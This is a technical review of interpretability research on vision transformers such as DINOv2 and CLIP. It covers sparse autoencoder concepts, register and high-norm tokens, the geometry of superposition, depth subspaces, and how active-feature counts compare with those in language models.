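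Classification uses a larger share of the dictionary than segmentation or depth estimation. Fel and colleagues think this is probably because a classifier with 1,000 classes has more independent outputs. The concepts that matter for one task also resemble one another more than randomly chosen concepts do.

In segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel. On the standard dataset ADE20K, the 50 most important concepts for this task all fire along the outlines of objects. They respond to different things, such as animal ears, the edges of towers or the spines of sea urchins, but always in a narrow band at the border. Fel and colleagues write in the 2026 conference version that segmentation relies "exclusively" on boundary detectors. This claim is too strong, because the ranking covers only 50 of 32,000 concepts and a segmentation model also has to classify the region inside the outline.

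For depth, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and recorded how the 100 most relevant concepts responded. Three clusters emerged:

- Perspective concepts respond to converging lines. Warping the image and high-pass filtering, which keeps only rapid changes in brightness, affect them most.
- Shadow concepts respond to soft gradients of light, and local median filtering, which smooths shadows away, affects them most.
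- Texture concepts respond to changes between fine and coarse detail, as between a sharp foreground and a blurred background. Both overall blur and median filtering affect them.

These match cues people use to judge depth with one eye, and DINOv2 learned them without depth labels. However, the clusters are not sharply separated. Median filtering affects both shadow and texture concepts, and Fel and colleagues say in their summary for a general audience that most depth concepts respond to a mixture of cues.

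### Concepts that fire away from the object

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts fires almost everywhere in the image except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They stop firing when the animal is removed, even though they look like background detectors.

The evidence comes from a masking method called RISE. It covers random parts of the image, runs the model again and records the concept's strength. For each location, it then averages the strength over all the runs in which that location stayed visible:

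$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big],$$

where $x$ is the image, $m$ the random mask, and $f$ the model and SAE together. With 8,000 runs per map, the region that mattered most for an Elsewhere concept was the animal itself, where the concept doesn't fire.

Fel and colleagues read this as negation, roughly "there is a rabbit in the image, but not here". The conference version allows a simpler reading, that attention has spread evidence about the rabbit to the other tokens. RISE can't distinguish between these readings, because hiding the rabbit would switch the concept off under either one. These concepts may also rank high partly because the importance measure favors concepts that fire on many tokens, and the background covers more patches than the object in most photographs.

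Patch tokens also carry information from other patches, so a heatmap of where a concept fires can mislead. For example, a heatmap of the "rabbit" Elsewhere concept would suggest that the model recognises rabbits by the grass around them. The heatmap shows which tokens carry the concept, but only an intervention on the image can show which pixels the concept depends on.

Other models behave similarly. In the version of Murphy's small classifier without attention, the patches of one image often voted for the equivalent of more than 50 different classes, but with attention they largely converged. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, compared each patch token of a supervised ViT-B/16 with the class token. The most similar tokens came mainly from the background. Masking their patches in the input didn't reduce accuracy, even with more than half the image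 gone, whereas masking the least similar patches reduced it by up to 60%.

### What the class and register tokens hold

The class token and the registers have no patch of their own, so they might hold different concepts from the patch tokens. To test this, Fel and colleagues measured the entropy of each concept's footprint. If $p_t$ is the share of a concept's total activation that falls on token position $t$, the entropy is $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$. A concept that fires only on the class token has an entropy of 0 bits, one spread evenly over the four registers has 2 bits, and one spread evenly over all 261 positions has about 8 bits.

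Most concepts have high entropy and can fire almost anywhere. Some low-entropy concepts are tied to a part of the grid, such as the left side or the bottom. Exactly one concept fires on the class token alone, in every image. It is closely related to the class token's position vector and seems to work as an identity tag. Hundreds of concepts fire only on registers.

A concept such as "rabbit" can fire on both the class token and patch tokens, so having only one class-only concept doesn't mean the class token is nearly empty. If the dictionary were divided in proportion to token counts, the registers, at 1.5% of the tokens, would have 490 atoms of their own and the class token about 120. The hundreds of register-only concepts are therefore unsurprising, and the single class-only concept is the stranger result.

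Register-only concepts mostly correspond to properties of the whole photograph, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style, rippled light cast by water, or wide-angle lens distortion. These interpretations come from inspecting images, and no published test has yet shown that, for example, adding motion blur to a photograph activates the matching register concept in this dictionary.

### High-norm tokens and the invention of registers

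Registers were introduced to fix a problem found in DINOv2. LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels, worked well with DINO but poorly with DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues traced this to patch tokens with a very large norm, or vector length. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of tokens were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background, and they appeared only after a third of the training run.

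To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues applied their position probe to them and added probes for the content of the whole image:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |

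High-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch and gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens as working memory. When they added registers to serve this purpose, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. LOST's success rate with DINOv2 on one benchmark rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, still below the 61.9% reported for the original DINO. With OpenCLIP, registers made LOST slightly worse.

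Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model. Their results for other models were less consistent. OpenCLIP-B, a small model, had at least as many high-norm tokens as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, so size alone doesn't explain them. In DINOv2-L, some patches received a lot of attention without having a high norm. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe identified the exact position of high-norm tokens slightly more often than that of ordinary ones (8.2% against 6.8%), although its errors were larger on average. The loss of local information is clearest in the model where Darcet and colleagues first measured it.

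### What produces the high norms?

The immediate cause of the high norms is now fairly clear, at least in two models. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that the high norms in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 appear after the MLP in layer 6, and that fewer than ten of its neurons seem to drive them. For a set of ten such "register neurons", they copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and they could arrange high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. Changing random neurons had little effect. Results for DINOv2-L were similar.

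This suggested a way to add registers without retraining. Jiang and colleagues appended one extra token, initially all zeros, and moved the activations there. With this change, DINOv2-L scored 49.1 on ADE20K segmentation, the same as a version trained with registers and slightly above the original's 48.2. The added token also took over the content of the high-norm patch tokens. A probe predicted the ImageNet class from it with 84.5% accuracy, the same as from a high-norm patch token.

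Deleting the activations, rather than moving them, reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so the model evidently depends on them. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) supports this with the finding that when the high-norm tokens in a vision transformer are masked, a few other tokens take on their extreme norms and their role in attention.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes one explanation for why training produces such neurons. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when the head has no useful information to add. The head can do little harm by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero, and an extreme activation makes such a token easy to single out. This fits well with Darcet and colleagues' observation that the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP stood out in the queries and keys but not in the values. Jiang and colleagues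 also report that a bias in the attention step can replace the high-norm token. If that bias is the same for every image, the heads don't depend on the token for information about the image, even though the probes show that it can contain some.

Shi, Yu and Yang instead blame what they call lazy aggregation. They argue that because an image-level label doesn't specify where the object is, and attention can move information between any two tokens, the model stores the meaning of the image in the plentiful background tokens. They measured how often the patch token most similar to the class token lies inside the object's bounding box. The figure was 42.7% for a supervised ViT and 68.4% for a convolutional network. Adding registers to the ViT removed the high norms but left the figure at 41.5%. In a smaller ViT, restricting attention to small windows in every layer raised the figure from 50.1%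 to 59.8% but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

This is good evidence that global attention spreads image-wide information into the background, but weaker evidence that this spreading explains the high norms. The background bias was present from the start of training, whereas the high norms in DINOv2 appeared much later, and the original DINO has the bias (45.3%) without the high norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues still consider the source of the high norms an open question.

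Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no high-norm tokens in DINOv2-B, the model behind the 32,000-atom dictionary, even without registers. Yet the version with registers has hundreds of register-only concepts, so registers in this model must do more than absorb extreme activations. Their contents are of little use for identifying objects, since a classifier that received the registers as well as the class token and the average patch token scored 84.9%, against 85.1% without the registers. Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest that the registers repeat information in the class token. Another possible explanation is that the register-only concepts represent properties such as lighting and lens distortion, which are little help in identifying the object in a picture.

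## Are a vision transformer's features packed as nearly orthogonal directions?

If a vision transformer packs its features as the linear representation hypothesis proposes, a dictionary learned from its tokens should have low coherence, meaning that any two atoms are nearly orthogonal. Fel and colleagues checked this on their 32,000-atom dictionary of DINOv2-B. Most pairs overlap very little, but a minority overlap far more than chance would produce, and some point in almost opposite directions. The atoms also cluster in some parts of the space and leave others nearly empty. It is harder to tell whether DINOv2 arranges its features this way or the sparse autoencoder (SAE) creates the pattern as it learns the dictionary.

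### Two dictionaries for comparison

A measured overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline, so Fel and colleagues built two artificial dictionaries of the same size, each with 32,000 unit vectors in 768 dimensions. One consists of random directions, like an SAE's dictionary before training. The other approximates a Grassmannian frame, the arrangement that minimizes the largest overlap between any two vectors, called the coherence. No formula gives such a frame at this size, so they used an iterative solver, which reached a coherence of 0.066 after six hours on a data-centre GPU. This is above the Welch bound of 0.036 but far below the value of about 0.21 for random directions.

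Training left the dictionary further from the Grassmannian frame than it was at its random start. The dot products between learned atoms have a flatter peak around zero and heavier tails than those of either the random start or the Grassmannian frame. Some of the dot products in the tails come from tight clusters of similar atoms.

The dictionary's singular values measure how evenly its atoms fill the space. There are 768, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the square of each is the total squared length of the atoms along that direction. If the atoms were spread perfectly evenly, every singular value would be $\sqrt{32{,}000/768} \approx 6.5$. Random matrix theory predicts values between about 5.5 and 7.5 for a random dictionary, so random atoms are already close to even. The learned dictionary's values fall much more steeply, which means many atoms share some directions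 and few use the rest.

This doesn't independently confirm the heavy tails, because a dictionary with a steep spectrum must also have larger overlaps. The derivation of the Welch bound showed that the average squared overlap is smallest when the eigenvalues, here the squared singular values, are all equal.

The Hoyer score tests something else, namely whether an atom uses only a few of the token's 768 entries:

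$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt d - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1}.$$

Here $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and $\|x\|_2$ is the length. The score is 1 for a vector with a single non-zero entry and 0 for one whose entries all have the same size. Random Gaussian vectors score about $1 - \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.202$. The learned atoms score slightly higher than this and far below 1, so concepts in DINOv2 don't correspond to single entries of the token. This is consistent with superposition but doesn't test it, because 768 exactly orthogonal directions would score similarly if rotated at random.

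### Atoms that point in opposite directions

The negative tail of the dot products contains a few nearly antipodal pairs. Fel and colleagues give examples such as white and black shirts, vertical and horizontal lines, and left and right. Each pair has an absolute cosine similarity close to 1, so a single pair exceeds the hypothesis's limit on coherence.

Taken literally, that limit is too strict. The SAE allows only positive strengths, so it needs two atoms for any property that runs between two extremes. A method that allowed negative strengths could describe black and white shirts with one atom. The toy models of superposition also produce opposite directions for features that never occur together, since a ReLU can separate them. Pairs of opposite directions therefore contradict the Grassmannian picture but not superposition.

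Ivanov and colleagues distinguish overlap that only saves space from overlap that reflects a real relation, and that distinction applies to these pairs too. The two shirt atoms look related, since a grey shirt would naturally fall between them. It is less clear whether the two line atoms are related. A patch with a window frame contains both vertical and horizontal lines, and two opposite vectors of equal strength would cancel. Such images would be a good test of whether the line atoms form one axis.

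Antipodal pairs also matter for search and clustering by cosine similarity. The two atoms in a pair describe the same property, even though their similarity is near −1, a value that would normally indicate extreme dissimilarity.

### Do atoms that fire together lie close together?

Prieto and colleagues found that related words form clusters in their small models of text, so the clusters in DINOv2's dictionary might also contain concepts that occur together. Fel and colleagues compared two matrices. $Z^\top Z$, where $Z$ contains the codes of all tokens, measures how strongly each pair of atoms fires together, and $DD^\top$ contains the atoms' dot products. The correlation between the matrices is 0.28, so firing together accounts for only about 8% of the variation in similarity ($R^2 = 0.08$). On a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, lines between the atoms that most often fire together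 form a tangle rather than separate neighbourhoods.

Even this weak link may be partly a matter of arithmetic. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives

$$\sum_{i,j} (Z^\top Z)_{ij}\,(DD^\top)_{ij} = \|ZD\|_F^2,$$

the total squared length of the reconstructed tokens, which is positive for any model. Fel and colleagues point out that a positive relation could therefore be built into every method that reconstructs tokens as linear sums. The identity doesn't quite guarantee a positive correlation, because a correlation first subtracts each table's average.

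Sparsity probably has the opposite effect. With an average of eight atoms per token, an SAE would waste one by using two nearly parallel atoms for the same token, so similar atoms should tend to fire on different tokens. The 0.28 reflects both these effects and whatever structure DINOv2 has, so it would be unwise to read much into it.

### Atoms that serve the same task

Usefulness for a task better predicts which atoms lie close together. Fel and colleagues took the 100 most important concepts for each of classification, segmentation and depth estimation. The atoms in each set overlap more than those in random subsets of the dictionary. Their singular values also fall faster, especially for segmentation and depth, so each set occupies relatively few dimensions. When they plotted the top 500 concepts for each task on two principal components, the segmentation concepts traced an arc and the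 depth concepts split into two groups. The classification concepts were widely scattered, and a random set showed no structure.

Concepts that help with the same task share a small part of the space, but some of their similarity comes from how they were selected. The importance measure favours atoms aligned with the task's linear probe, so the top concepts are all partly aligned with the same probe vectors and hence with one another.

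A rough calculation shows that selecting atoms by their alignment with a probe can't by itself produce much clustering if the atoms are evenly spread. In a random dictionary, the 100 atoms best aligned with a probe direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.11 with it, which would add only about 0.01 to the similarity between any two of them. But if the dictionary already has clusters, selecting atoms along almost any crowded direction would return a cluster. Selecting atoms with probes trained on shuffled labels would be a useful control.

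"Use" here also means use by a probe that researchers fitted afterwards, which doesn't show that DINOv2's own layers read the same subspaces.

### Could unequal variance explain the clustering?

Fel and colleagues offer a less interesting explanation, which is that tokens may vary much more along some directions than others (anisotropy). An SAE trained to minimise squared error reduces that error most by describing the high-variance directions in detail, so it places more atoms there. They also speculate that the final layer normalisation, which rescales each entry of the token by a learned factor, stretches the cloud of tokens into an ellipsoid.

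The dictionary's design makes this explanation more plausible. Its atoms are weighted averages of real activations, a constraint introduced in *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), so they tend to take on the shape of the token cloud. The cloud could be elongated even if the model's true features were exactly orthogonal, because some features are stronger or more common than others.

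How much overlap could this produce? Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-I*, measure the spread of a token cloud with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. It equals 768 if all 768 components have the same variance and 1 if a single component has all of it. Random vectors drawn from such a cloud, centred on the origin, have a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$. An even cloud gives the familiar 0.036. A participation ratio of 100 would give 0.10, nearly three times as much, without any grouping by meaning.

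The random and Grassmannian dictionaries have no preferred directions, so comparing the learned atoms with them can't rule out that variance alone explains the overlap. A fairer baseline would be random vectors with the same covariance as DINOv2's tokens. If the learned atoms overlapped more than these vectors, variance alone could not be the reason.

There is little evidence on how anisotropic vision transformers are. Kapil and Upla trained one small supervised model, a ViT-Small/16, on 100 ImageNet classes for 100 epochs. After each epoch, they computed the covariance of the 197 tokens from each of 1,000 images. In most layers, the leading component's share of variance fell during training, and the variance spread over more directions. The early layers remained the most anisotropic, and the final class token ended up the least anisotropic. We therefore can't assume that training concentrates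 token variance in a few directions. But the objection depends on how much anisotropy remains in the output of DINOv2, a different model trained with a different goal.

Other experiments could test whether the clusters come from the model or from the SAE. Researchers could whiten the tokens, rescaling them so that every direction has equal variance, and then train a new SAE. Any clusters that remained could not come from unequal variance, although whitening would also amplify directions that contain mostly noise. Researchers could also build artificial tokens from nearly orthogonal atoms, with realistic differences in how often each one fires. If an SAE trained on these tokens returned clusters, the clusters in DINOv2's dictionary would be weak evidence about DINOv2. A third option is to study the weight matrices without an SAE, since the spectral tools of Ivanov and colleagues apply to any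 weight matrix.

### Looking for depth without a dictionary

Linear probes can also find a task's subspace without learning a dictionary. In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) applied them to the Large versions of a masked autoencoder (MAE), iBOT, and DINOv2, which adopted iBOT's method of predicting hidden patches. The main task was to estimate depth in photographs of rooms.

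They began with three decoders of increasing power and joined the tokens from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 as input. The linear probe and the small MLP each see one patch at a time, while the third decoder, DPT, also combines information across patches. The scores give the percentage of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth:

| Model | Linear probe | MLP | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|
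| DINOv2-L | 91.6 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| iBOT-L | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| MAE-L | 60.3 | 63.9 | 70.2 |

A linear probe recovers nearly all the depth information from DINOv2 that the stronger decoders can. With MAE, the MLP adds 3.6 points over the linear probe and DPT adds another 6.3, so more of the depth information is encoded nonlinearly or requires combining several patches. Even with DPT, MAE remains far behind DINOv2.

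To find out how many dimensions the linear probe needs, Zhou and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to its weights, $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the token, ordered by how strongly the probe responds to them. The experimenters kept the first $k$ columns, $V_k$, and replaced each token $a$ with its projection

$$\tilde a = a\,V_k V_k^\top.$$

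They then ran the unchanged probe on $\tilde a$. As controls, they either projected tokens onto $k$ random directions or removed the top $k$ directions.

For MAE, 32 directions recovered more than 98% of the full linear score. DINOv2 needed at least 64, which is still under 2% of the 4,096 dimensions in the joined tokens. Both controls scored below 18%. DINOv2's leading directions were also stable. When Zhou and colleagues trained the probe from three random starting points, the subspaces of up to 16 dimensions had a similarity above 0.93.

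So a few dozen directions are enough for the probe. The controls don't rule out depth information in the remaining dimensions, though, because the unchanged probe was trained to use the directions that were missing. A new probe trained on the remaining dimensions would be a fairer test. The task also favours a small subspace, because the probe sorts depth into a limited number of ordered bins (256 in the paper's example) and neighbouring bins probably need similar weights.

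Zhou and colleagues say that DINOv2 compresses geometry into few dimensions whereas MAE disperses it. On the joined layers, MAE needs fewer directions than DINOv2 to reach its own best linear score, probably because a linear probe can recover only coarse depth from it. But MAE's information is more dispersed in other ways. MAE gains more from combining patches, and it needs more directions when the probe reads a single layer. Up to layer 11 of DINOv2, a probe limited to eight directions does almost as well as the full probe, while in MAE the same limit lowers the score from the earliest layers. With 64 or 128 directions, all three models come close to their full linear scores at nearly every layer.

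Training data and scale presumably contribute to these differences, along with the training goals. DINOv2 and iBOT both match image summaries and predict hidden patches, but they differ by almost ten points with the linear probe.

### Where depth is easiest to read

The probe on the joined layers also gives a rough indication of which layers it relies on. Zhou and colleagues divided its squared weights among the four:

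| Model | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 17.2% | 35.8% | 36.7% | 10.3% |
| iBOT-L | 26.9% | 28.4% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| MAE-L | 19.5% | 28.4% | 32.7% | 19.4% |

In DINOv2, the two middle layers have 72.5% of the total weight and the last layer has about a tenth. The pattern is weaker in MAE, with 61.1% in the middle layers, and only iBOT is close to even. Weights are an imperfect measure, because a probe needs smaller weights on a layer with larger activations.

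Separate probes on each layer of DINOv2 avoid that problem, and they also show a decline. Accuracy peaks at layer 18 of 24 for surface orientation (the direction each visible surface faces), at layer 21 for depth, and at the last layer for segmentation. In MAE and iBOT, orientation also peaks first, but depth and segmentation have no clear order. Information about scene geometry therefore becomes harder to read linearly near the end of DINOv2, while object categories become easier to read. A nonlinear decoder might still recover some of what the linear probe loses.

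The 32,000-atom dictionary describes only DINOv2-B's output. If depth is most readable before the output in the Base model, as it is in the Large one, a dictionary trained on activations from a few layers earlier might contain more depth concepts or arrange them differently.

### Local dimension during training

Singular values and participation ratios measure how many directions a whole set of vectors spreads in, which can exceed the number of properties that vary freely. For example, a circle spreads in two directions, but its intrinsic dimension is one because a point on it can move only forwards or backwards.

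*TGO-II* (Kapil and Upla, 2026) estimated this quantity for class tokens during the training of a ViT-Small/16, again on 100 ImageNet classes for 100 epochs. Its method, TwoNN, divides the distance from each vector to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. This ratio is usually closer to 1 in higher dimensions, because the volume around a point grows faster with distance. For evenly scattered points, the median ratio is $2^{1/n}$ in $n$ dimensions, which is 2 on a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions.

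In nearly all layers, the estimated dimension rose quickly early in training and then levelled off. At the end of training, it was highest in layer 8 of 12 and fell substantially after layer 10, with layer 12 among the lowest. These results come from one training run and 1,000 images, too few to estimate a high dimension accurately, so the differences between layers are more informative than the absolute values.

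In *TGO-I*, the final class token spread its variance over more directions than any other representation. This can be consistent with the low value at the end if the class tokens form a tight cluster for each of the 100 classes. The centres of 100 clusters can spread over as many as 99 directions, even if images within a cluster differ in only a few ways. Kapil and Upla did not test for such clusters, but a classifier's training rewards them. If the clusters exist, much of the late spread in variance comes from separating the classes, so the spread is not a count of the features packed into each token.

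## Does packing in vision transformers differ from packing in language models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often use far more atoms to reconstruct an image patch than a text token. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports about 500 or more active atoms per patch in CLIP-B/32, a CLIP model with 768-dimensional tokens and patches 32 pixels wide. For GPT-2 Small, a language model whose tokens also have 768 dimensions, it cites 12 to 74 atoms per token at comparable explained variance. If these counts reflect the models rather than the SAEs, a patch token holds roughly 7 to 40 times as many features as a text token, and it is doubtful that features in vision are sparse enough for superposition.

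Joseph and colleagues suggest four possible explanations and leave the question open:

- Images may carry more information per token than text, and they may lack its power-law statistics, in which a few words are very common and most are rare.
- CLIP-B/32 cuts an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, so each patch covers a larger share of the input.
- Patch tokens and class tokens have different statistics and may need different numbers of atoms.
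- Researchers developed the training methods for language models, and these methods may find sparse descriptions of images less well.

### How training settings affect the count

The SAEs with the highest counts use a penalty on the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a coefficient that sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. For patch tokens, Joseph and colleagues chose this coefficient separately for each layer. In eleven of the twelve layers it is below one in a million, and the SAEs use about 760 to 1,010 atoms per patch and explain 99% of the variance. In layer 10 it is one in ten thousand, and the SAE uses 89 atoms per patch and explains 72%. The figure of 500 falls between these counts, and different coefficients would have given a different figure.

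A token with 768 numbers never needs more than 768 atoms. If more are active, they are linearly dependent, so we can adjust their strengths without changing the sum until one reaches zero. An SAE that uses 1,000 atoms per token has therefore not found a sparse description, and its weak sparsity penalty put little pressure on it to find one.

The class token gives a direct comparison of training methods, because Joseph and colleagues trained both penalty SAEs and TopK SAEs on it. From layer 7 onwards, the TopK version explains more variance with far fewer atoms. These are the last four layers:

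| Layer of CLIP-B/32 | Penalty SAE: active atoms | Penalty SAE: variance explained | TopK SAE: active atoms | TopK SAE: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 623 | 76% | 64 | 87% |
| 9 | 522 | 74% | 64 | 85% |
| 10 | 534 | 74% | 64 | 86% |
| 11 | 386 | 65% | 64 | 84% |

This strongly supports the explanation based on training methods, at least for the class token. In TopK SAEs with 64 or 128 active atoms, Joseph and colleagues still found atoms that responded to several unrelated things, and they suggest that vision may need more active atoms.

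*Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports how much variance SAEs leave unexplained across all tokens, including patches, in 12 vision encoders. With about 30 active atoms per token, the SAEs leave between 3% and 22% unexplained, with 9.9% for CLIP-B/16 and 3.9% for DINOv2-B. One of the penalty SAEs in *Prisma*, trained on all tokens in layer 2 of CLIP-B/32, needed 718 active atoms per token to explain about as much variance as the CLIP-B/16 SAE. The comparison is loose because the patch sizes differ, but the gap is large enough to make it hard to believe that CLIP needs 500 atoms per patch.

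Explained variance makes the sparse SAEs look slightly better than they are. For CLIP-B/16, the average cosine similarity between original and reconstructed tokens is 0.92, which implies an error of roughly 15% of a typical token's squared length. The unexplained variance is only 9.9%, probably in part because the SAE almost perfectly reconstructs a small set of outlier tokens that can contribute a lot of variance.

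Differences within a single SAE are more informative, since all its tokens have the same penalty. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 to 700 active atoms per patch token, with more at the centre of the image than at the edges. This may reflect richer content at the centre, where photographers tend to put their subject. The class token has few active atoms in the early layers, as expected since it starts out the same for every image, and many more from about layer 6 or 7. Both patterns may also partly reflect vector length. When a token doubles in length, its potential squared error quadruples but the penalty only doubles, so training favours using more atoms for longer tokens.

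### Does dividing by the number of tokens make the counts comparable?

To allow for patch size, Joseph and colleagues divide the 500 atoms per patch by 20, because CLIP-B/32 has about 20 times fewer tokens per input than GPT-2. The result, 25 atoms per patch, is well within the range for GPT-2. In effect, they spread the whole image's active atoms, about 25,000, over 1,024 imaginary tokens. They seem to do the same with an SAE for the Kandinsky image encoder, which reportedly uses 122,631 atoms for a single class token. Dividing that by 1,024 gives their adjusted figure of about 120.

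The calculation does show that an image and a long text can have similar total atom counts. At 12 to 74 atoms per token, 1,024 text tokens use between about 12,000 and 76,000. But features interfere when they share a vector, and dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change how many share it. The adjustment is therefore not justified for questions about packing.

A short text shows the problem. GPT-2's causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first 50 tokens of a long text have the same activations, and the same number of active atoms, as they would if the text ended there. A 50-token text is about as long as CLIP's input, so it would need no adjustment for length, and the full gap between 500 and 12 to 74 would return.

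Patch size may still be part of the reason for the gap. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels can contain an eye, some fur and a piece of background, while a smaller patch might contain only one of them. Researchers could test this by training matching SAEs on CLIP-B/32 and CLIP-B/16 and comparing how many atoms each needs per patch to reach the same quality. If patch size matters, CLIP-B/16 should need fewer. That would be a finding about the model and would not justify dividing the count by 20.

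### What would 500 active features do to a readout?

Suppose for a moment that a patch token really held 500 features of equal strength in random directions. The typical interference on each readout is $\sqrt{k/d}$, here

$$\sqrt{500/768} \approx 0.81,$$

compared with a true signal of 1. About one in nine of the features that are present would have a negative readout. In a dictionary of 49,152 atoms, the size used in *Prisma*, about 13,000 absent features would have readouts above 0.5, and the largest would be around 3.4. No threshold could separate present features from absent ones. Reducing the interference to 0.10, the level for eight active features, would take a token with 48,000 numbers.

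More careful decoding wouldn't help much. Any 769 atoms in 768 dimensions are linearly dependent, so two different sets of 500 atoms can add up to exactly the same token. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation would need an estimated $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, or about 2,300, ignoring constant factors.

CLIP works, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Many of the 500 atoms may be pieces that a weakly penalised SAE uses to reduce its error, rather than features. Features that often occur together may also be closer to orthogonal than random directions are, as in the toy models of superposition when there are enough dimensions.

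The strengths may also be very unequal, and L0 counts every active feature equally. The typical interference is $\sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2/d}$, so weak features contribute little. Ten features of strength 1 and 490 of strength 0.1 give an L0 of 500 but produce interference of only 0.14. The ten strong features are then easy to read, while most of the weak ones are hard to distinguish from the interference.

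### Why eight atoms can describe the same kind of token

Fel and colleagues set the DINOv2-B dictionary to use an average of eight atoms per token before training, and found that these explain a little over 88% of the variance. Because they chose the number eight in advance, it doesn't show that DINOv2 is far sparser than CLIP or GPT-2.

The remaining variance could contain many more features. If the eight atoms have strength 1 and the missing 12% consists of features of strength 0.1 at right angles to each other, there would be about 110 of them. An SAE limited to eight atoms would leave them out, and one with a weak sparsity penalty would include them, so the same token could have an L0 of 8 or of nearly 120. The missing part could also contain dense features, which are present to some degree in every patch and so don't suit a short list of active atoms. Fel and colleagues call the representation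 "partly dense".

Other vision SAEs have the same limitation. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for instance, fixes the number of active features at 20 for a Large CLIP model. Fixing the number is reasonable for finding readable concepts, but it doesn't measure how many features a token holds.

### Language-model counts are uncertain too

The range of 12 to 74 for GPT-2 comes from one family of SAEs. Joseph and colleagues also cite work in which TopK SAEs for language models performed best with 32 to 256 active atoms.

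Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tried to find the right L0, the average number of atoms active per token, instead of choosing one. They trained SAEs with 32,768 atoms on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, at many values of L0, and averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms in each SAE. In toy models whose true features are known, this average is lowest when the SAE's L0 matches the true one. A wrong L0 makes the SAE mix features that tend to occur together, and the mixtures resemble each other.

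In both language models, the average rises sharply below an L0 of about 200. SAEs near that value also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks of predicting a property from a few atoms. Many public SAEs for language models have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low. They add that the minimum is sometimes broad, so the method is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding an exact optimum.

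Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b have wider tokens than GPT-2, with 2,304 and 2,048 dimensions respectively. An L0 of 200 is just under a tenth of their width, equivalent to about 70 active atoms in 768 dimensions. By this measure, language models are less sparse than they appear in many public SAEs, but still much sparser than 500 active atoms in 768 dimensions. Training the same series of SAEs on patch tokens would give a fairer comparison and needs no labelled data.

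### Comparing both kinds of model with one method

Vompa ran the same tests on CLIP and a language model, Qwen3-4B, with 32 active atoms and four times as many atoms as dimensions. A plain TopK SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in Qwen and 70% in CLIP. This appears to confirm that language is much sparser than vision.

But the explained variance is misleading here. When Vompa replaced the original activations with the rebuilt ones, the loss (the model's prediction error) rose from 1.98 to 2.08 in Qwen and from 1.70 to 1.75 in CLIP. The two losses measure different tasks, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but the missing 0.1% of variance in Qwen evidently contains information that the model uses. A likely reason is that a few extreme activations, which Vompa notes in the language model, account for most of its variance, so an SAE can score very well by rebuilding those and little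 else. Equal explained variance is therefore a poor basis for comparing L0 between the two kinds of model, which also weakens the original comparison between CLIP and GPT-2.

The distribution of atom strengths may be a more genuine difference. In Qwen, a few atoms are very strong and the rest fall off steeply, while in CLIP the strengths are more even. This affects which decoder works best. Matching pursuit picks one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution before looking for the next, so it removes the extreme values first. In Qwen, it cut the increase in loss from 0.10 to 0.04, while a method that repeatedly revises all the strengths together did not clearly help. In CLIP, both methods cut the increase from 0.056 to between 0.02 and 0.03.

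More even strengths would also explain why vision SAEs need more atoms to capture a given share of the variance. But the evidence comes from one layer of each model, using pet photographs for CLIP and simple children's stories for Qwen, and either dataset could be unusually uniform.

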